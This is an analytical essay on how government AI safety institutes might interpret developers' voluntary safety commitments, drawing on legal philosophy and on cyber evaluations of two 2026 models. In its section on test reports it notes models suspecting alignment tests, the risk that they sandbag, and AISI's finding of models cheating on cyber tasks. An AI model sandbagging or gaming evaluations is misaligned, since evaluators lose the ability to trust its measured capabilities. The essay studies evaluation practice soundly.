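# Government AI safety institutes as interpreters of developers' safety commitments

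## The institutes and the commitments developers have made

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test the most capable AI models and study the harm those models could do. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was given a longer name in the autumn of 2026. Both publish reports and guidance, and both test models from developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. Neither institute can fine a developer or block a model's release.

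Over the same years, developers publicly promised to look for dangerous abilities before releasing a model, to name the level of risk at which they would hold back, and to put adequate safeguards in place. These commitments are voluntary and loosely worded. A company can believe it has kept one while a careful critic believes it has not, even when the two agree on every fact about the model. Somebody has to say what the commitments require. Nobody gave the institutes that job, though they seem like natural candidates because few people outside the companies know the models as well.

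### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, an earlier government team, and opened in the same month as the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its founding document is *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The paper gives the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. The institute was to evaluate advanced models, do basic safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

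The department also wrote that the institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". Its evaluations would not aim to designate any system "safe", and it would hold no responsibility for release decisions. Those last two limits may matter more to how commitments are interpreted than the institute's lack of power to punish. If AISI announced, a week before a release, that a developer's safeguards were adequate, it would come very close to calling the model safe to release. Yet the same paper lists "the efficacy and limitations of system safeguards" and "the adequacy of cybersecurity measures" among the subjects AISI should study. AISI can therefore measure how well a safeguard works, but the department did not give it the job of deciding whether the safeguard works well enough for a release.

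In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and narrowed its focus to serious risks with a bearing on security, leaving aside bias and freedom of speech. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government broke up the parent department, and Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office. Two days later a press release, Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), said that responsibility would go to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses a taskforce charged with using AI for economic growth. When AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* at the end of November, the foot of the web page still named the old department as AISI's parent.

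The AI Security Institute (AISI) is large for a body of its kind. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and lists access to leading models before release among its resources. DSIT stated in its annual report for 2025–26 that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models. In a written answer of March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan told the House of Commons that AISI also works with developers to measure capabilities and "recommend risk mitigations". Recommending a new safeguard implies that the existing ones are inadequate, so AISI presumably forms opinions on adequacy regularly. It gives these opinions to developers as advice, and the developers decide what to do with them.

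All of this depends on developers' consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could give it one. Their recent example was a White House request that led to AISI losing its early access for 17 days that autumn. Members of Parliament reached a similar conclusion the day after the article appeared. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including a "lack of statutory powers for model access" and the absence of both independent verification of safety claims and a "power to stop".

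### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI, originally called the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the name in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. He complained that national security had been used for too long as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He also said that the centre would keep checking that commercial systems were secure.

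The centre was renamed again after President Trump ordered the whole federal government, in the autumn of 2026, to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA reworking its communications and digital systems to comply. NIST's page for the centre now gives its official name as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but still uses the older abbreviation, CAISI, for the centre's assessment of a Chinese model.

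That page also states most clearly what the centre may do. The centre serves as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing. It helps to write guidelines and voluntary standards, signs "voluntary agreements" with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, and assesses foreign systems. The list doesn't include any power for CAISI to demand a model or delay a release, or any mention of the promises developers have made.

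CAISI's instructions from NIST might affect how it interprets such promises. NIST tells it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Developers have also promised to watch for models that copy themselves or escape human control. AISI's programme has included those dangers from the start, but CAISI would have to interpret its brief more broadly to cover them. NIST also asks CAISI to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and a strict reading of an American company's promise could easily look like help for a foreign regulator.

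### Joint pledges, company frameworks and testing agreements

Developers' first commitments were joint pledges. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The most important one for testing covers red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming for "all major public releases of new models within scope", with help from independent experts. They would give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, to hacking, and to a model's ability to replicate itself. They also promised to report on each significant new model, including the results of dangerous-capability tests so far as they could responsibly publish them. The text sets no threshold,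 meaning a level of capability or risk at which a company must act, and gives no government body the right to run tests. A company could satisfy the red-teaming clause by hiring its own outside experts.

The scope clause in the July commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. When a second group of companies signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead compared each new model with the signatory's own best existing one. A developer that trails the leaders and releases a model as good as theirs but no better would therefore be committed to the full red-teaming programme under the September wording, but to none of it under the July wording. Both versions lapse once "regulations covering substantially the same issues" come into force, and neither specifies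 whose regulations would count.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, go much further. Sixteen companies signed at the start. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The central promise is that each company will publish a safety framework explaining which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under clause II, the company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Under clause IV, it goes ahead with a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. In the extreme case, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

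The Seoul text mostly qualifies the role of outsiders. Risk assessments "should" take account of external evaluations, home governments "should" contribute to setting thresholds, and companies "should" share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors such as their home governments, but in each case only "as appropriate". Under Clause VIII, each company is to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its adherence to its own framework, so a company could comply by explaining that none do.

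The definition of "home government" has an awkward result for AISI. It means the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, and none of the first sixteen signatories has its headquarters in Britain. Nine are American. So CAISI can speak for the home government of most of the leading developers, while AISI, which helped to bring the text about and has tested dozens of models, comes in only as a third-party evaluator or a "trusted actor". Governments did mean to do some of the interpretive work together. At the end of the summit 27 nations undertook, in UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, to develop shared risk thresholds, including agreement on when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without appropriate mitigation. The signatories of the companies' pledge had been told to produce thresholds of their own by early 2025 in any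 case. (American developers have since added another set of voluntary promises, the White House Accord of September 2026.)

The second kind of text is the companies' own frameworks, which contain most of the working detail. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the testing organisation METR, counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. By then, twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments. IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung are among the signatories missing from the count, ten months after the deadline. Checking this commitment takes little interpretation, because it specified what companies had to publish and by when. Interpreting a framework once it exists is harder. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at meaningful help that would let a novice, someone with basic relevant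 training, create a known threat. Developers also revise their frameworks often, which the Seoul text allows if they publicly explain why. A critic therefore has to establish which version was in force on the day of a release before asking whether the company followed it.

The rest are testing agreements between a developer and an institute. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on risks and how to reduce them. CAISI concluded further agreements in May 2026. AISI also gets early access by arrangement with developers. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) reported that AISI was evaluating the newest models after work with developers and the US government. These arrangements give an institute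 the knowledge of a model that any informed reading of a commitment would need, but they do not make the institute the judge of whether the developer has kept that commitment.

### Where honest readers part

The word "intolerable" can be read in two ways. On the first reading, clause II leaves the level of risk to each company, so whatever threshold a company publishes defines what is intolerable for the purposes of the promise. On the second, a threshold so vague or so high that no plausible model could cross it fails to honour the clause, because the drafters wrote in their closing note that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", and because governments are expected to give input. I think the wording supports the second reading on vagueness, but it contains almost nothing about how high a threshold may be.

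"Adequately mitigated" is even harder to interpret. Suppose a model has crossed its threshold for help with biological weapons, the developer has trained it to refuse such requests, and outside testers get past the refusals after forty hours of skilled work. The developer has broken its promise if adequate safeguards must stop a determined expert, but has kept it if they need only stop nearly everyone who would realistically try. DSIT wrote in 2023 that the safeguards of the day could not prevent determined actors from misusing AI systems, so on the stricter reading no developer could have released any model past its threshold. Perhaps the promise should be that strict, but it is hard to believe that the sixteen companies that signed it understood it that way.

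The meaning of phrases about help to would-be attackers depends on what the help is compared with. The July 2023 text refers to the ways in which systems can "lower barriers to entry" for making weapons. A model that summarises a chemistry textbook lowers a barrier slightly for someone with no internet connection and hardly at all for someone with a search engine and a library card. OpenAI's 2025 threshold is tighter because it specifies who receives the help and what they must be able to make with it, but it still leaves "meaningful" open to interpretation. If 5% of novices in a trial complete a laboratory task without the model and 9% complete it with the model, one reader could call the help meaningful because the success rate nearly doubled, while another could disagree because nine in ten people still failed. Even a well-run trial cannot settle which reader is right about what counts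 as meaningful.

The promise to test before "deployment" also leaves room for interpretation. The companies that signed in 2023 limited their red-teaming to major public releases. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks "before deploying that model or system", but their text does not define deploying, although it defines "frontier AI" and "home governments". A developer may let its own staff and software agents use a new model for months before any customer sees it. In ordinary commercial usage, that model has not yet been deployed. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee writes of "internal deployment", and on that usage the developer's duty to assess began on the first day the model was used inside the company. The word "before" is also loose, since a test that ends the night before a launch satisfies it even if nobody could have acted on the result.

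British ministers have so far added more such terms. According to the Cabinet Office, Narayan told developers in his October speech, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." He did not say how much control is adequate. AISI, which is part of the same government and was testing the newest models that week, is the body one would expect to know. Neither AISI nor CAISI can compel a developer to accept its interpretation. The question is whether they can still settle what such terms require through their published reports and guidance, and what they would need before developers, and the people who judge developers, treated their interpretation as authoritative.

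## Interpreting a commitment and having authority over its meaning

Suppose a developer has promised to withhold a model or add safeguards if the model "significantly helps" a novice build a biological weapon. An institute runs the kind of trial imagined earlier, in which 5% of novices complete a laboratory task without the model and 9% complete it with the model. The developer releases the model with no new safeguards. Critics say it broke its promise, and the developer denies this. Settling the dispute and acting on the result would take four different acts, which are easy to confuse.

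### Four acts

Measuring means finding out what the model does, which here is to raise the success rate from 5% to 9%. This takes a lot of judgement, because somebody has to decide who counts as a novice, which task can stand in for building a weapon, and how much elicitation to do (the tools, prompts and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's full ability). But two teams that agreed on all of this should get roughly the same figures, whatever they thought of the promise.

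Interpreting a commitment means saying what its wording requires. The institute might announce that a model "significantly helps" if it raises novices' success rate by at least 50%. It could announce this before the model existed, and the interpretation would apply to every developer that had used the same words. The model in the example meets this threshold because it raised the success rate by 80%. It would fall well short if the phrase required a rise of ten percentage points.

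Judging compliance means deciding whether a developer kept a specific commitment. This requires a measurement and an interpretation of the commitment. It also requires knowing which version of the company's safety framework was in force, what its staff knew on the day of release, and whether the safeguards it already had should count. An institute could have excellent measurements and a clear interpretation and still not know enough to judge.

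Imposing a consequence means using legal power to fine the developer or stop the release. Bad publicity does not count, because newspapers and customers decide for themselves how to react to a judgement.

A body can measure, interpret or judge without the power to impose consequences. A university laboratory could run a trial, a professor could write a book on what the phrases in a commitment mean, and a newspaper could conclude that a company broke its commitment. Conversely, a government with the necessary powers can block a release without any view of what the developer promised. Interpretation matters most here because every judgement of compliance relies on an interpretation of the commitment, even if nobody has stated it.

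### What authority is

Authority is narrower than influence. If the institute publishes an argument for its "at least half" reading and the argument convinces the developer's staff, the institute has influenced them without exercising authority. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer (2008) explains in *Authority and Authorities* that the force of an authoritative statement comes from its source, not its content. A parent who has run out of arguments and shouts "Because I said so!" is relying on authority alone. So an institute has authority over a term's meaning when developers, and the people who judge them, treat the fact that the institute gave a reading as a reason to use it, even where they would have read the term differently.

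That definition describes what people do, not whether they ought to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes de facto authority, which people accept and generally obey, from normative authority, which they have good reason to obey. An institute could have either kind without the other, because people might widely follow its interpretations even if they were poor, or ignore them even if they were excellent.

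The same entry distinguishes theoretical from practical authority. A theoretical authority, or expert, gives people a reason to believe something, as a doctor does with a diagnosis. A practical authority gives them a reason to act, as a legislature does with a speed limit. The institute acts as an expert when it reports its 5% and 9%. Its reading of "significantly helps" is harder to classify. Insofar as the words and their purpose already determine one answer, the institute is still acting as an expert. But perhaps nothing makes a rise of 50% the right threshold and 40% the wrong one. Anyone who then uses 50% because the institute chose it is treating the institute as a practical authority, which needs more justification.

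Joseph Raz gave the best-known justification, which he called the service conception of authority. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, later modified parts of it and defended it against critics. It combines three claims:

- An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs.
- A directive replaces some of those reasons in people's deliberation, so they don't weigh it alongside them.
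- The normal way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that the person would probably comply better with those reasons by following the directives than by working from the reasons directly.

The developer in the example already has reasons to keep its word and to avoid arming novices. On Raz's account, the institute has authority over the meaning of "significantly helps" if the developer would act on those reasons more reliably by following the institute's interpretation than its own. An institute could therefore have authority on biology but not on hacking, and over a start-up but not over a company with fifty virologists.

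Lawyers also distinguish binding authority, such as a higher court's ruling, from "persuasive" authority, such as a textbook or a foreign judgment. Schauer thinks "persuasive authority" contradicts itself, because a judge who finds the reasons persuasive does not need the source. He prefers to call such sources optional. A judge may ignore an optional source without doing wrong, but she may also follow it as a genuine authority. For example, American federal judges in the Tenth Circuit do not have to follow the Second Circuit, an appeals court with a high reputation in securities law. A Tenth Circuit judge who distrusts her own grasp of securities law may still do so, even if she suspects the Second Circuit is wrong. Authority also does not have to be absolute. Schauer compares it to a lunch appointment, which creates a real obligation even though a sick relative can override it. AISI's and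 CAISI's readings could have this optional, overridable authority without any change in the law.

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished between a ruling being final and its being correct. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he imagines a game whose players at first keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The players' own opinions of the score no longer affect the result, but the scorer can still make mistakes, because the scoring rule has not changed and the scorer has a duty to apply it. In a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion", the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer decides, so no ruling could be mistaken. Ordinary games can survive some bad rulings, but if the scorer ignores the rule often enough, the players must either stop accepting the rulings or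 admit that they are now playing scorer's discretion.

Anyone may interpret a developer's safety commitment, and so far nobody's interpretation is final. This resembles Hart's example of a game without an official scorer, in which the players apply the scoring rule themselves. Hart thought players could manage tolerably well this way, but they are rivals who can all see the field. A developer mostly applies its commitment to itself, often with information that nobody else has. An institute could improve matters by becoming an experienced interpreter whose opinion others trust, without having the final say. If a government did one day make the institute's interpretations final, the commitment's wording would still limit them. For example, even an institute with final authority would be wrong to deny that a model "significantly helps" novices after it had raised their success rate from 5% to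 80%.

### The argument for authority without enforcement

The case that an institute with no power to punish can nevertheless be authoritative has four premises:

1. A developer that makes a public promise does not alone fix what the promise means.
2. An institute is better placed than others to say which reading serves the promise's purpose.
3. Others therefore have reason to follow the institute's reading, even where they would have chosen a different one.
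4. That reason does not depend on sanctions.

A developer could object to premise 1 on the grounds that it did not have to promise anything and could have chosen weaker words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes promising as a power to impose a duty on oneself, and philosophers in the consent tradition hold that nobody may impose duties on others without their agreement. If the institute reads "significantly" more strictly than the developer meant it, the developer has a duty it never agreed to.

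But a public promise differs from a private resolution because other people rely on it. A government may put off legislation because of it, for example. What those people could reasonably take the words to mean therefore has to count for something. A similar debate concerns whether people consent to a state's authority by continuing to live there. One side argues that others can reasonably interpret staying as a commitment to obey the law, and David Hume objected that most people cannot afford to leave. A developer's promise is a much easier case, because the developer spoke explicitly and could have declined. If the developer alone fixed the meaning, it would also be like a player keeping score in a game where the score is whatever the scorer says, and it could never break its promise.

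This reply has limits, because a developer can define its terms when it makes the promise, for instance by stating that "significantly" means a tripling of the success rate. That leaves little for an institute to interpret. Critics who think a tripling is far too lax are objecting to the promise itself.

An institute that tests models from several developers can compare them, whereas each developer knows mainly its own, and the institute has no product to sell. These advantages make Premise 2 look plausible at first, but technical skill does not give the institute the right to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose ten people a year would attempt the laboratory task with bad intentions. If the trial predicts their results, a rise of four percentage points means four extra successes in a decade. If a thousand people a year would attempt it, the figure is four hundred. The institute's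 scientists may be the best people to estimate these numbers. But deciding how many extra successes are too many, and how to weigh them against the medical research that the same model speeds up, is a political choice about which they have no special knowledge.

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me...*, rejects Raz's test both as a guide to when a person should accept an authority and as an account of when a state is legitimate. Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the test does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, adds that sound outcomes cannot completely explain a democracy's authority. If these critics are right, legitimacy depends on who made a decision and how, as well as on whether it was good. It then matters that voters can remove a minister who tolerates too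 much risk but not an evaluator.

The objection succeeds against part of premise 2. Much of a reading still depends on factual questions, such as whether the laboratory task resembles the hard steps in making a weapon, whether a search engine would have helped as much, and whether a week's training would close the gap between the groups. The answers can rule out some readings. For the rest, the institute can give a conditional reading. It could say that if ten people a year would try, and the public will accept at most one extra success in a decade, then any rise above one percentage point is significant. Ministers or legislators can set that tolerance. If neither the government nor the institute does, the developer, which is also unelected, decides how much risk other people must bear. This doesn't give the institute's scientists a mandate to set the tolerance, but leaving it to the company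 doesn't keep politics out of the decision. Premise 2 therefore holds for the factual part of a reading, and for the whole reading only when someone with political standing has set the tolerance.

One could accept all this and still deny premise 3, that anyone should defer. Himma considers a patient whose doctor tells her to eat more vegetables. If the patient can get the benefit of the advice by giving it "great weight", he argues, she has no reason to let it replace her own judgement. A developer could likewise give the institute's reading great weight and still make up its own mind. Stephen Darwall raises a different objection in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011). Even if people would do better by following someone, he argues, that is the wrong kind of reason for thinking that person has authority over them. Elsewhere he gives the example of a financial adviser whose client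 would be richer for following her instructions. She still has no standing to demand that he follow them, and he does not answer to her if he ignores them.

Raz replied to Darwall that a person can have a duty to follow directives without owing that duty to whoever issued them. This fits the institutes well because the developer made its promise to the public and answers to the public. The institute therefore does not need a right to demand anything. The developer is also less free than the adviser's client, who may decide that he doesn't care much about money. Once a developer has promised to act if its model helps novices build weapons, it can no longer treat the question of whether the model does so as optional.

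Himma's point is harder to answer, though he limits it himself. He allows that full deference can make sense when the expert is so much more competent that second-guessing them risks a disastrous mistake. The gap probably is that wide for most journalists and members of parliament. A leading developer with its own biologists may know its model better than the institute does, and on competence alone it need only give the institute's reading great weight. However, Raz thought that people deciding whether to let someone else judge should consider the danger of bias in their own judgement, and a developer deciding whether 9% is "significant" has a product waiting to go on sale. He also thought that political authorities earn much of their legitimacy by securing coordination. Developers have to use the institute's line itself to secure that benefit, because if five of them each give it great weight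 and then adjust it, the public gets five different lines and cannot compare the companies.

Expertise and coordination may still not be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews a refinement of Raz's view by Nathan Adams, who requires an authority to be trustworthy and to accept the responsibility that comes with changing what other people have reason to do. Neither institute clearly meets this requirement. AISI's founding document disclaims responsibility for release decisions, and CAISI has instructions to protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. Premise 3 is most convincing for an institute that openly takes responsibility for its interpretations and accepts blame when they turn out badly.

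One practical objection to Premise 4 is that a company with a launch date will not act on a reason that nobody can enforce. One developer might follow the institute's interpretation and delay its model by three months, while a competitor ignores it and takes the customers. Large groups often need somebody who can enforce a common rule as well as announce it, and Schauer himself notes that force often backs an authority.

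Sanctions, however, supply a different kind of reason. Philosophers discuss a dictator's child whose orders people obey because the father's government will respond with violence if they don't. These people have an excellent reason to obey, but it seems perverse to say the child has authority. Hart similarly rejects the argument that no rule binds a judge who faces no physical penalty for departing from it. On his account, people show that they accept a rule when they justify their conduct by it and criticise themselves and others for departing from it. A book that no court is formally obliged to follow can also become very hard to ignore. By Schauer's count, two Massachusetts appeal courts have cited one handbook on the state's law of evidence more than a thousand times, and he thinks a lawyer would have to be brave or foolhardy to argue a point of evidence there without addressing the handbook.

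So premise 4 still holds as a claim about reasons. The example of the competitor who takes the customers shows that a developer can have a reason to follow the institute and not act on it, and that it loses more by following the institute when others don't. The Massachusetts example also comes from a profession in which judges publish their reasoning and lawyers go through it line by line. Developers have no comparable custom, and we would need experiments and case histories to find out how far unenforced findings change what people do.

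### A scale of weight

Authority also comes in degrees. Schauer describes how sources gain it gradually, as people use them. English courts once refused to let anyone cite a living author. In 1945 the House of Lords cited Arthur Goodhart, who was alive, and later courts hesitated a little less each time until the prohibition had withered away. A reading of a safety commitment could gain weight in the same way. Its weight is the degree to which others need a reason to depart from it, and four steps are enough to describe where it stands:

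1. Ignored. The developer decides whether 9% is significant without mentioning the institute's reading, and nobody finds this odd.
2. Cited. People mention the reading when it suits them. A developer whose model falls under the line points to it, and a developer whose model is over the line leaves it out.
3. Needing a reasoned answer. A developer may use a different reading but has to explain why in public, and critics treat silence as a failing. This is close to what Himma means by great weight.
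4. Treated as settled. Developers and critics no longer argue about what "significantly helps" requires, only about whether a particular model does it. The reading has replaced their own, as Raz's account requires, although it may still be mistaken and the institute may still revise it.

In Schauer's view, even a selective citation carries a little authority, because showing that somebody has made a claim before makes it slightly more plausible. A source gains more authority when leaving it out begins to look strange. A Tenth Circuit judge who decided a securities case without mentioning the Second Circuit would break no rule, but the omission would surprise some readers, and Schauer suggests that the more surprising such an omission is, the less optional the source has become.

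An institute's reading of a commitment can have more authority with some people than with others. Journalists might treat it as settled while the largest developers cite it only when convenient. Frequent citation is therefore weak evidence of authority, and better evidence comes from cases where people follow the reading against their own interests. If a developer's own biologists thought a rise from 5% to 9% was insignificant, but the company held the model back because the institute had set a lower threshold, then the institute's reading was authoritative for that company.

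## What a test report says about the meaning of a threshold

AISI and CAISI publish measurements far more often than interpretations. But testing a model against a phrase like "significantly helps" requires first deciding much of what the phrase means, so test designers interpret the threshold even if they don't intend to. The best evidence of how they do this comes from cybersecurity. In the spring of 2026, AISI tested two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both developers published accounts of what outside testers had found.

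### From a threshold to a score

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives OpenAI's definition of "Critical", its highest threshold for cyber ability. (A system card is a developer's own account of how it tested a model and what safeguards it added.) A model counts as Critical if, "without human intervention", it can find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also counts as Critical if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets". The definition contains no numbers, list of systems or time limit, so testers have to supply them.

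Testers first interpret the threat that the threshold describes. "Hardened" roughly means well defended, so a tester who takes the word seriously will disregard a model's ability to break into badly defended companies, even if it could break into thousands of them. Testers then choose tasks that can stand in for the threat. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 look for new flaws in a selection of widely used, well-defended programs, including web browsers. That choice is sensible, but it assumes that a browser is a "critical system" and that the selection can represent "many" such systems.

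Testers also need a human baseline, which in cybersecurity is usually the time people take to complete a task. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its main cyber suite and used experts' estimates for the rest (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, May 2026). In biology, thresholds mostly concern help given to people, so the baseline is what those people could do without the model. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker (*System Card*, 2026). If a company used the previous year's tools instead, it might find only a small gain at every release, and no model would ever cross the threshold even as the total gain since 2023 kept growing.

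The choice of model version also matters. Developers train the public version of a model to refuse dangerous requests, which hides much of its ability. OpenAI therefore gave both AISI and CAISI an extra version of GPT-5.5 that refused less. Testing that version means interpreting the threshold as a limit on what the model can do and considering the safeguards separately.

Even a model that doesn't refuse may sandbag, or do badly on purpose, if it recognises a test of dangerous abilities. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, examined GPT-5.5 before its release, and OpenAI summarised the results. In 22.1% of samples the model wrote something suggesting that it took the situation for a test of its alignment, up from 17.3% and 11.7% for early versions of two predecessors. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an incentive to score below 50% on one test, and it scored 99.6% anyway. That is reassuring,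 but the result might not hold for a test the model failed to recognise. In 52% of those samples it showed clear signs of suspecting a test, and in a few it correctly named the kind of test.

Testers also have to choose how to score the results. OpenAI ran its own simulated attacks sixteen times each and counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once. Under that rule, a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would pass about 81% of the time. AISI uses a much stricter standard in its work on trends, which measures the length of task a model completes with 80% reliability. OpenAI's rule suits an attacker who can fail fifteen times unnoticed, while AISI's suits one who may get only one chance. OpenAI's threshold refers only to what a model "can" do, which fits either rule.

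The last choice is which result counts as crossing the threshold. In one biology test, OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 to identify which one of five proteins binds to a target, and proposed 50% correct answers as the level that would raise concern. It reasoned that errors compound across the steps of a biological project, so a model that often fails at one step is not much use for the whole project. For Critical cyber ability, OpenAI set no percentage. It treated the model's failure to produce even one complete, working exploit of critical severity as evidence that the model was below the threshold.

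Two competent teams could reasonably make all of these choices differently and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold, even if they started from the same sentence in the same safety framework. During a joint exercise on testing AI agents in 2025, AISI and its foreign counterparts noted that even small changes in method can greatly affect the outcome.

### AISI's results on the two models

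Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* the same month. The evaluation covers two kinds of test. In the first, capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to find weaknesses in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts these tasks into levels from technical non-expert to expert. On the harder levels, it gave each model five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the chunks of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes. On expert tasks, which no model had completed a year earlier, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

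Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack combines dozens of steps. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack from beginning to end. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from a first look around a company's network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

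Mythos Preview failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. AISI warned against concluding that industrial plants were safe from the model, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so the test measured little of its skill with industrial equipment.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and reported AISI's findings in the model's system card. On expert tasks, the model succeeded in 66.7% (±15.9 points) of single attempts and solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. It completed the 32-step range once in ten attempts and failed the industrial range. In May, AISI published further range results, including some for a newer version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had since supplied.

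| Test | Mythos Preview, April | GPT-5.5, April | Newer Mythos Preview, May | GPT-5.5, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tasks, average success | 73% | 66.7% | – | – |
| 32-step company network | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Industrial control system | not completed | not completed | 3 of 10 | – |

OpenAI and AISI report different scores for GPT-5.5 on the 32-step range, and chance alone could explain the difference. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed at most once in about 38% of sets of ten attempts, and three or more times in about 32%. If a developer had promised to act once its model succeeded in a quarter of attempts, GPT-5.5 would have been below the threshold in OpenAI's account and above it in AISI's, possibly with no difference in the model. A numerical threshold therefore needs rules for how many attempts to run and what to do when the margin of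 error includes the threshold.

The improvement in Mythos Preview is harder to attribute to luck, since the newer version completed a range that no model had completed before. Both versions had the same name, and AISI concluded that large jumps in ability don't always come with a new release. A test result applies to one saved version of a model on one date. A company could therefore meet a commitment to test "before deployment" even if its model later changed enough to make the test out of date.

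Success rates also depend on what testers count as a success. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model cheats when it gets credit for a task by some route other than the one the designers meant to test. If it found the answer in the testing software, its success is no evidence that it could attack a company, but if it used a weakness that the designers had accidentally left in the simulated network, the same result would have been useful to a real attacker. Whether to count such cases depends on what the threshold is for. Other faults lower scores. In an earlier study of 6,390 transcripts from its automated tests, AISI found models refusing tasks and having trouble using their tools, both of which a careless tester would record as inability.

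AISI wrote that Mythos Preview could attack, on its own, at least small and weakly defended company systems once someone had given it network access. AISI's test ranges had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

### The results beside the developers' thresholds

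AISI did not announce that Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 had crossed a developer's threshold. Its report on Mythos Preview does not mention any of Anthropic's thresholds. In OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.5 tests, AISI judges that the model may be able to attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but gives no opinion on whether that meets OpenAI's Critical threshold. In May, AISI wrote that its evidence could not show when AI would reach "any particular capability threshold".

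This restraint is partly due to what the ranges can show. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns hardened targets, and AISI's ranges are soft ones, so a model could complete both ranges on every attempt without showing that it was Critical. While every model failed, the ranges could help to rule the threshold out, because a model that cannot take over an undefended network is very unlikely to take over a defended one. They lost that use once models began to pass. AISI has said it will build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to attacks. It would have to decide how much defence to install, and the results would bear directly on what "hardened" means.

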